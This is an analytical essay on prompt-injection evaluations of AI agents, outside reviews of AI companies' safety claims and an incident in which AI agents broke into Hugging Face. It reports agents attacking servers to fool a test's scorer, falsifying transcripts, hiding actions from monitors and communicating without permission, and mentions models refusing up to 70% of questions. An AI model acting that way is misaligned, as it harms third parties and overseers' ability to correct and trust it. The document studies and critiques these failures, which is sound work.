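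It is harder to establish whether OpenAI fixed the problem. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new models as "a new standard for professional work" and puts its section on safety and alignment near the end. The most convincing evidence would be the names of those two evaluations and the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on each, with enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The scores for GPT-6.1, which OpenAI cancelled, would embarrass the company, but they would let customers see whether GPT-6.2 stays within its instructions better than the model OpenAI withheld.

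## What a measured failure rate of zero shows

When a company's test finds no failures, the company has no weakness to report, so customers have to judge the test itself. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that no prompt injection attack in an outside evaluation had succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Even a product that fails once in a thousand attempts would get through 720 attempts without a failure about half the time. How much customers can conclude from a zero depends on how independent the attempts were and how closely the testers behaved like real attackers.

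### What Trajectory Labs tested

Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack reaches the agent through content it reads. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or a leak of private data. The firm ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model. All 720 failed against each of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

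The firm also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. With Auto-review, a Codex setting that plays a similar role to auto mode, 42 of 720 attacks succeeded (5.83%). In Full Access mode, 137 of 720 succeeded (19.03%). These successes make the zero more informative because they show that the attacks could work on a current product.

Anthropic calls the evaluation "independent" and, two paragraphs later, says that it commissioned the work. METR, by contrast, stated the limits on its independence at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

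The attackers had tuned their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. Anthropic points out that every model tested therefore faced unfamiliar attacks, but this also means that nobody tuned an attack to the models that scored zero. It is unclear whether using Opus 4.7 favoured Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Attacks developed on one Claude model may work better on other Claude models, which would favour Codex. But Anthropic may also have learned from Opus 4.7's weaknesses while training its successors, which OpenAI could not do.

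Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own simple software. This gave the two agents the same conditions, but left out the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a customer might have. According to the footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, so OpenAI's figure was already out of date when Anthropic published it.

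Anthropic uses the result as evidence for auto mode, but the evaluation provides little evidence about what auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. When Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks with Claude Code's permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the three models above, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, another 2,160 attempts would produce no successes about one time in seven, even if auto mode had no effect.

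### How high the true rate could be

Statisticians can turn a zero into an upper bound. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. For large n it is close to

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. By the same formula, testers would need about 30,000 independent failed attempts in a row to show with equal confidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

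The attempts by Trajectory Labs were probably not independent, because ten of them shared each scenario. If an attack fails once because the model recognises the trick, it will probably fail the other nine times too, and those runs add little. If all ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, the evaluation contains only 72 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 4%. The truth is likely to lie somewhere between, and a standard correction for grouped data estimates where:

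effective number of attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 attempts give about as much information as 131 independent attempts, and the bound is about 2.3%.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 suggests that successes do cluster. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. This would almost never happen if the successes were independent and the scenarios equally difficult. The 4% bound is therefore safer to quote, although it applies to the share of scenarios in which an attack would work, not the share of attempts.

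Testing three models doesn't tighten the bound much either, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios. Clustering also weakens the comparison with Codex a little. The 42 successes against Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios, and the difference between five scenarios and none, out of 72 each, is just small enough to be chance. The 137 successes in Full Access mode must have come from at least 14 scenarios, which is too many to be chance.

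Both bounds assume that the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of a larger population of attacks. No one can draw such a sample, because attackers keep inventing new kinds of attack. A kind missing from the set could succeed 100% of the time and the measured rate would still be zero. Willison made this objection the day after the announcement. He wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack involving third-party software that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

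Willison (2026) had raised a similar doubt in June about a set of 6,000 failed attempts to attack an agent. By the formula above, 6,000 independent failures would put the rate below 0.05%, but only for attackers of the same skill. Willison thought that training had made such attacks much harder, but wrote that the failures provided "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He advised against using an agent in any system where a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

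### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a 0.4% success rate, an attacker would have a 33% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Attackers can also try many targets at once. Anthropic notes in the system card that one set of hidden instructions on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page, a 0.4% success rate would mean about 40 hijacked agents.

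The formula can be checked against published results. Anthropic gave figures for Opus 4.7 after one attempt and after 100, and the system card gives figures for several models after one attempt and after 15. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results for an earlier model at three points. VentureBeat reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards.

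| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

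The formula overestimates the risk every time. Rounding might explain the gap for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.05% would give a risk of about 5% after 100 attempts. It cannot explain the gap for Opus 5, because even the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2% would give a risk of 2.2% after 15 attempts.

Most of the gap probably arises because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that an attack works half the time in 10 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 90. The average success rate on one attempt is 5%, so the formula gives 54% after 15 attempts. But the attacker succeeds in nearly all of the 10 weak scenarios and none of the others, so the actual rate is about 10%, and more attempts barely raise it. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 fits this pattern if that test used 14 scenarios, as the later test on Opus 5 did, because 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. All 200 attempts would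 then have failed in the other three scenarios.

Risk grows more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts, but an average failure rate doesn't show which scenarios are weak, and in those an attacker may need only a few tries. A vendor that reports an average should therefore also report how many scenarios failed at least once.

Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect, because it makes an attacker's later attempts better. The published figures show only the combined effect, so readers cannot tell from them how much learning added and how much uneven difficulty took away.

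The failure rates for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 aren't comparable because they come from different benchmarks, though the security firm Gray Swan built both. Anthropic stopped reporting the Opus 4.7 benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected because they worked on several models. Opus 5's rate of 0.2% on these harder attacks suggests that Opus 4.7's 0.1% was partly a result of an easy test, and doesn't mean that Opus 5 is weaker.

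### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 system card that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". OpenAI measured how much results depend on the attacker by comparing human testers with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained, on the same scenarios and the same model, GPT-5.1. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. In at least 71% of the scenarios, then, GPT-Red succeeded where the humans had failed. The human results alone would have made the model look far more secure than it was.

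Anthropic reports its own tests with attackers who refine their methods. In coding tasks, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting) and no safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes, which scan incoming content for hidden instructions, the rate fell to 0.18%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in four scenarios. Auto mode uses a classifier as well as the probes, so these results do not contradict its measured rate of zero. But they show that an attacker can get through in a tenth of the scenarios even when only about one attempt in 500 succeeds.

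This attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so a determined opponent could do better by practising on Opus 5 itself. Anthropic, by contrast, calls its tests in general deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know how the target is set up and risk detection each time they try. That argument is reasonable for attacks on a particular company's systems, but weaker for a product on general sale, because attackers can buy a subscription and practise on their own computers, where no victim would notice.

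The system card includes a second failure rate of zero, from Anthropic's internal test of browser use in Claude Cowork. The test made ten attack attempts in each of 129 environments that Anthropic says its models never saw in training. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 environments. With auto mode, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.2% counting by attempt and 2.3% counting by environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that the rate is zero only with auto mode on.

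This is better evidence for auto mode than the evaluation by Trajectory Labs, because the attacks often worked without auto mode. Against Opus 4.8, 31.5% succeeded without safeguards and one attempt in 1,290 succeeded with auto mode. Anthropic also chose environments in which the agent was certain to encounter the attack, so the agent could not pass by overlooking it. But Anthropic ran the test itself. It says that its attackers refined their methods against the model, but not whether they could rework an attack after auto mode had blocked it. Attackers who can do that are the most worrying for customers.

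A measured zero can also go out of date quickly, so customers can't assume it will continue. VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.6 system card, reported that no attack on the model succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting an attack success rate of 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, again without safeguards and with extended thinking. Either the newer model was weaker, the attacker was stronger, or the scenarios had changed.

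OpenAI's recent figures are also close to perfect in some tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report on an update that it released on 7 October, has a section on prompt injection. 鲍 gives the results in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in a test of whether the model keeps to the instructions with the highest authority, and 97.13% in a test of indirect prompt injection. The failure rate in the second test, 2.87%, is nearly 300 times the 0.01% in the first. The higher rate is more relevant to people who use agents, because agents mostly face indirect prompt injection.

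OpenAI used GPT-Red in these tests, and it also strengthens its models through adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself. If the same kind of attack appears in training and in testing, the results mainly show that the model has learned to resist GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, with higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content. In outside testing, Trajectory Labs succeeded with 19.03% of its indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode. Both figures can be right because the attacks were so different.

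Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to 鲍, OpenAI has warned that its models increasingly do so, and that they sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection attack. When Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal workings, it found cases where the model appeared aware that it was being graded but did not mention this. Neither company links these findings to its prompt injection results. But a model that becomes suspicious in a test will resist more attacks there than in ordinary work, and a count of failures does not show the difference.

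### The August challenge

In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that each of three variants of a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded in three or four of five runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

Five runs give a very imprecise rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95% for three successes in five runs, and about 28% to 99% for four. Rehberger himself described the results as representative of "a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". He also chose the attack because it worked, so his rate does not estimate how often attacks in general succeed.

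The result is still strong evidence that this attack works far more often than the bounds from the Trajectory Labs evaluation would allow. If the true success rate were 4%, fewer than one in 1,500 sets of five runs would have three or more successes. Even a 15% success rate, the bottom of the wider interval, would be a serious risk for an attack that is easy to repeat.

Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs measured how often a prepared set of attacks succeeded, while Rehberger measured how often one attack succeeded after he had developed it for this product. Suppose that one in every 30 scenarios an attacker could devise is as weak as the one he found. A random set of 72 scenarios would contain none of them about 9% of the time, so a measured rate of zero would not be surprising. But a real attacker does not choose scenarios at random, and will keep using a weak one after finding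 it. The share of weak scenarios determines how long the search takes, but the attacker's success rate after that depends only on how weak the chosen scenario is.

Test designers also tend to write the kinds of scenarios they already know. An attack that depends on a new idea is less likely to be in a prepared set than one in 30 would suggest, so the evaluation was poorly suited to finding it. The remedy is to let skilled people attack the finished product, with auto mode on, for as long as they need, and to report what they found and how long it took. Anthropic published results for earlier models from a live bug bounty, in which participants attack its newest model directly, and says it is setting one up for Opus 5.

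Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. He paraphrased the rest of its reply as saying that auto mode exists for convenience and relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had not commented publicly on the finding. If the paraphrase is accurate, the company does not treat auto mode as a security boundary. Rehberger doesn't either, and he recommends running coding agents in a sandbox.

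The reply is consistent with the August announcement's caveat that auto mode does not eliminate risk. It is much harder to reconcile with an informal remark by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who joked, as Willison reported, that the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. A best-effort classifier can make that combination less dangerous but cannot remove the danger entirely.

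### What Anthropic could have claimed

Anthropic's statement that no attack in the evaluation succeeded is true, and it disclosed most of the details a careful reader needs. But the details are scattered, and the announcement includes no upper bound. A version that matched the evidence could have read as follows. The wording is an illustration, not Anthropic's own:

In July 2026 a firm we hired ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each on three models, against Claude Code version 2.1.205 with auto mode on. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. Because runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, attacks could succeed in up to about 4% of scenarios like these. The firm developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to auto mode, so a skilled attacker who targets the product may succeed much more often. The models resisted almost all of these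 attacks even without auto mode, so the test does not show how much protection auto mode adds. We recommend a sandbox for any work in which one successful attack would be unacceptable.

The evidence still supports the strong claim that Anthropic's newest models resisted a set of unfamiliar attacks that often worked on a leading competitor. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker was also ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Anthropic's internal browser test supports the claim that auto mode blocks most attacks that would otherwise succeed. None of these results shows how well auto mode resists attackers who study it and design an attack to get past it.

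Within weeks, Rehberger's report would have required one correction to the statement. "May succeed much more often" would have become "has succeeded in most runs of one published attack", with the date, the model and the number of runs. Customers who had read the original wording would have had no reason to feel misled.

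## What outside reviewers have found that companies had not reported

Rehberger found a weakness in auto mode without Anthropic's help, because anyone can buy the product and attack it. But outsiders who want to know why a model misbehaved inside a company, or how long its staff overlooked the problem, have to ask the company for evidence. In a few cases, a company has shared enough evidence for outsiders to publish their own account alongside the company's.

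### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day and wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability they were taking with some safeguards switched off. A week later, it clarified that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

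Fuller accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out the outside team's findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
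|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | To obtain the test's solutions | To cheat on the test, in many cases after they already had the answer | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model | Mainly an internal research model | About 95% the research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Damage at Hugging Face | Access to servers, extent not given | Code run on 41 server processes, four private code repositories copied | Outside the agreed scope |
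| OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings | No warnings mentioned | Signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Outside the agreed scope |

The accounts differ most on the motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could produce a correct answer to any of their tasks within hours of making contact with each other, so they no longer needed solutions by the time they attacked Hugging Face. But the agents expected the scorer to also check how they had got the answer, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

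Keeping the solutions where agents cannot reach them, the simple remedy that the July explanation suggests, would have done little about agents that already had the answers and wanted to deceive whatever judged their work. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents tried to fool the scorer and showed no interest in fooling people. But companies also use automated judges to watch agents at work, so the finding matters beyond this test.

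By August OpenAI had accepted much of this. Its summary still listed looking up solutions online as a main cause, but added that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer. OpenAI had the outside team's findings when it wrote its report, so readers cannot tell whether it would have corrected the July explanation without them.

Both sides agree that the test contributed to the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. It also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues cite the test designers' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

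Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness and said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had traced the agents' belief in an extra check to the test's published paper and code, but the instructions also gave them reason to believe in one.

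The outside team also found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All the cases it found involved small experiments. The falsification affects the team's own evidence as well as its verdict on the agents, because the team relied on those transcripts. It thought larger falsification would probably have left signs, but could not rule it out.

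OpenAI itself reported the most damaging facts about its conduct. In late May an internal team noticed an agent communicating with other agents without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The activity that led to Hugging Face began the next day. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that agents were communicating with each other, although the internal team had seen this weeks before.

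OpenAI's July statement mentioned none of these signs and credited the company's security team with discovering the activity. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Forlini reports that OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did call its July findings preliminary, and its staff may not have connected the earlier signs by then.

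Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this part of the account. OpenAI had limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the six days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated, and whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but OpenAI commissioned that evaluation.

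### What the outside team could check

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation of such an incident would require that investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The team at OpenAI got most of the records and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut the model down and closed it to its own researchers too. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

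OpenAI selected the records, and its selection affected the findings. On its first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler rule. Using the larger set on its third visit, the team discovered that a term it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. Without that visit, the mistake would probably have gone into the published report.

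The team looked for remaining gaps by drawing a random sample of 100 messages the agents had exchanged and trying to find the transcript behind each. It concluded that the agents in its records had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check would catch an accidental gap more easily than a deliberate one. Hugging Face's report that it cut the agents off on 13 July is more independent evidence, and it matches the transcripts.

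The AI agents that did most of the team's analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The researchers never caught the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than a hundred in the private one, so the team paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One removal they noted concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which may help explain its behaviour.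 They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their judgements during drafting, but they stand by their substantive claims.

### Attacks on the companies' own monitoring

While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, as it stood on 21 July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions.

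These faults differ from the ones OpenAI had reported. OpenAI reconstructed events and found alerts that its staff had misjudged. The outside researchers looked for ways to avoid raising an alert at all, which an investigation of past alerts is unlikely to reveal. OpenAI claimed in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought one of those safeguards, the classifiers for hacking, would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they had no mandate to test it. The pilot may have examined a different monitoring system, but the weaknesses it found are a reason to test OpenAI's claim before accepting it.

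OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but the public saw only a broad summary, released on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. They expect more openness in future evaluations.

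Anthropic allowed a similar exercise, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. He found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR did not think any of them severely undermined the company's main claims. At both companies, a researcher with inside access found vulnerabilities in safeguards within about three weeks, but neither exercise shows how many remain.

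### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR doesn't investigate an incident when it reviews Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk. It examines whether the company's evidence supports the company's conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. The review also led to changes in the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

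One correction concerned Anthropic's account of its own training. Anthropic relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to see whether it is pursuing a goal it should not have. If training penalises the model for writing down such goals, it may learn to stop writing them down while still pursuing them. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

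METR also arranged private interviews with Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether those answers matched what staff believed. It had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistency with the answers, which is reassuring but proves little. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

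Anthropic and METR still disagreed about what a model can hide. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that bad behaviour may not need complicated reasoning, so the model could act on a bad goal without writing anything about it. METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it, which would make its good behaviour in tests less convincing. Anthropic largely agreed with METR's review and with a second review by an internal team, but did not endorse every concern. It chose to publish before everyone agreed.

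Anthropic's redactions caused less dispute. METR found them justified on balance and checked that the company had marked each one, so that readers know where text is missing. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described some of the missing material in general terms. For its later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had withheld text that could help people misuse its models or would reveal commercially sensitive details. Technical staff across the company can read the full version, so they could at least object to a redaction they thought misleading.

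METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of the Opus 4.6 report. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but raised two major objections. The first was that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. The second was that Anthropic had offered little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own, relying mainly on a small survey of its employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

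Such reassurance is available only after the company has released the model, which is too late for the decision it would support. A customer who read Anthropic's report at launch would have reached the same conclusion on weaker evidence.

Anthropic gave METR details in private correspondence that were missing from the published report. An automated scan of its training exercises, meant to find ones that might encourage a model to seek power, had failed on 4% of them, and staff had done only a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also disclosed problems with the method of a test that measured how well the model could carry out hidden side tasks, and said that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This correction made the model look safer, so METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but the mistake also made it slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors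 in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the version it first received and of a revised version, so that readers can see what changed.

METR's sharpest disagreement was over the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating research. The section again relied on an employee survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the survey's size, wording and coarse questions. It would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR issued its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*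 (2026), but it still recommends the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three cases but found fault with the argument for it. These reviews are good evidence that Anthropic's arguments need checking, but poor evidence that it understates the risk of its models. The company does not always get that check in time. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, which covered events only up to 15 July. The Trust had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) was written. METR reviewed two sections of the company's report after that.

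METR also tried to study several companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company could leave without notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the project was not designed to hold companies firmly to account. Readers cannot tell from such a report whether a company with worse findings withdrew.

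### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results at the same time. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards for the tests.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially their willingness to help with misuse. Every model it tested except o3 was somewhat too ready to flatter or agree with users. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 generally followed the highest-authority instructions well. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one test of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which limited their false answers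 but also made them less useful.

A competitor has less reason than the developer to overlook a fault, and its praise is more believable because it gains nothing by praising a rival. But both companies knew they were about to publish results on each other's models, which may have encouraged politeness. Each company also used tests it had developed while working on its own models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the two.

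Customers can also learn little about finished products from the results, which soon became outdated. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

### How quickly companies tell those affected

Outside reviewers usually learn of an incident only if a company discloses it or a victim notices. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the break-in to its agents, but it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government about access to a Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the access in August 2026 and told the government on 10 September.

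The company may have needed that time to establish what had happened. The cases also differed in that Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting, though two cases cannot show that this made the difference. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered may need to change its passwords and check its records immediately, even if the company's investigation is incomplete. An accurate report may come too late to help if it is published weeks later.

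### Outsiders who make mistakes or sell security

Outside testers can also cause the incidents they are supposed to help prevent. Anthropic attributed the incidents it disclosed in July 2026 to a testing partner's configuration error. That explanation is plausible, but each side benefits if the error was the other's. Independent investigators would need the test's settings and the instructions each side gave the other, and they would have to ask why neither noticed that the models were connected to the internet.

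Some outside critics have a product to sell. ClawSecure, which disputes Anthropic's figures, sells security for agents, so it gains customers if people distrust the protection in Anthropic's products. That doesn't make its criticism wrong, but readers should expect the same details about its tests as they would from a vendor.

The security testing firm Mindgard reported failures in the safeguards of Moonshot, a Chinese LLM developer. Moonshot responded by citing high refusal rates in its own tests. Both results can be correct, as with Rehberger's attack and the Trajectory Labs evaluation. Moonshot's tests would refute the report only if they included the same kinds of request and the model refused them.

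Security firms have a reason to publish their most striking result, and developers have a reason to publish their best average. When a firm reports a weakness, the developer can respond usefully by rerunning the firm's attacks on the current version and publishing the results, including how many still succeed.

### Which faults each side tends to find

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations done after release. Developers' reporting on topics such as bias and environmental impact was sparse, often superficial, and in some areas declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could report reliably on the sources of training data or the cost of training. The study concerns social effects, so it supports only a loose comparison with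 security.

Companies are best placed to find faults that show up in their internal records. No outsider could have known that OpenAI's on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert in June. Companies can also discover that their measurements are wrong, as Anthropic did with its test of hidden side tasks, although readers may not hear of it. Companies are less reliable at explaining why something happened, perhaps because staff have little reason to keep looking once an early explanation fits the visible facts. Within a day of connecting the attack to its agents, OpenAI had settled on the explanation that they were trying to steal solutions.

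Outside reviewers often find faults in a company's reasoning, such as a conclusion that rests on a small survey or an assumption nobody had checked. They also find weaknesses in safeguards that appear only when someone tries to defeat them. They are much less likely to find events that fall outside their agreement with the company or that left no trace in the records they received. Finding some faults takes both the reviewer and the company. For example, METR had reason to question Anthropic's answer about training pressure on Opus 4, but only Anthropic could search its records and discover that the answer might be wrong.

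## Whether incentives push safety claims past the evidence

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk but found the company's arguments for them weaker than presented. Honest staff can overstate or understate the strength of an argument, but commercial pressure favors errors that make a product look safer. The law and the threat of public embarrassment discourage such errors, though less consistently.

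### Security that buyers cannot see

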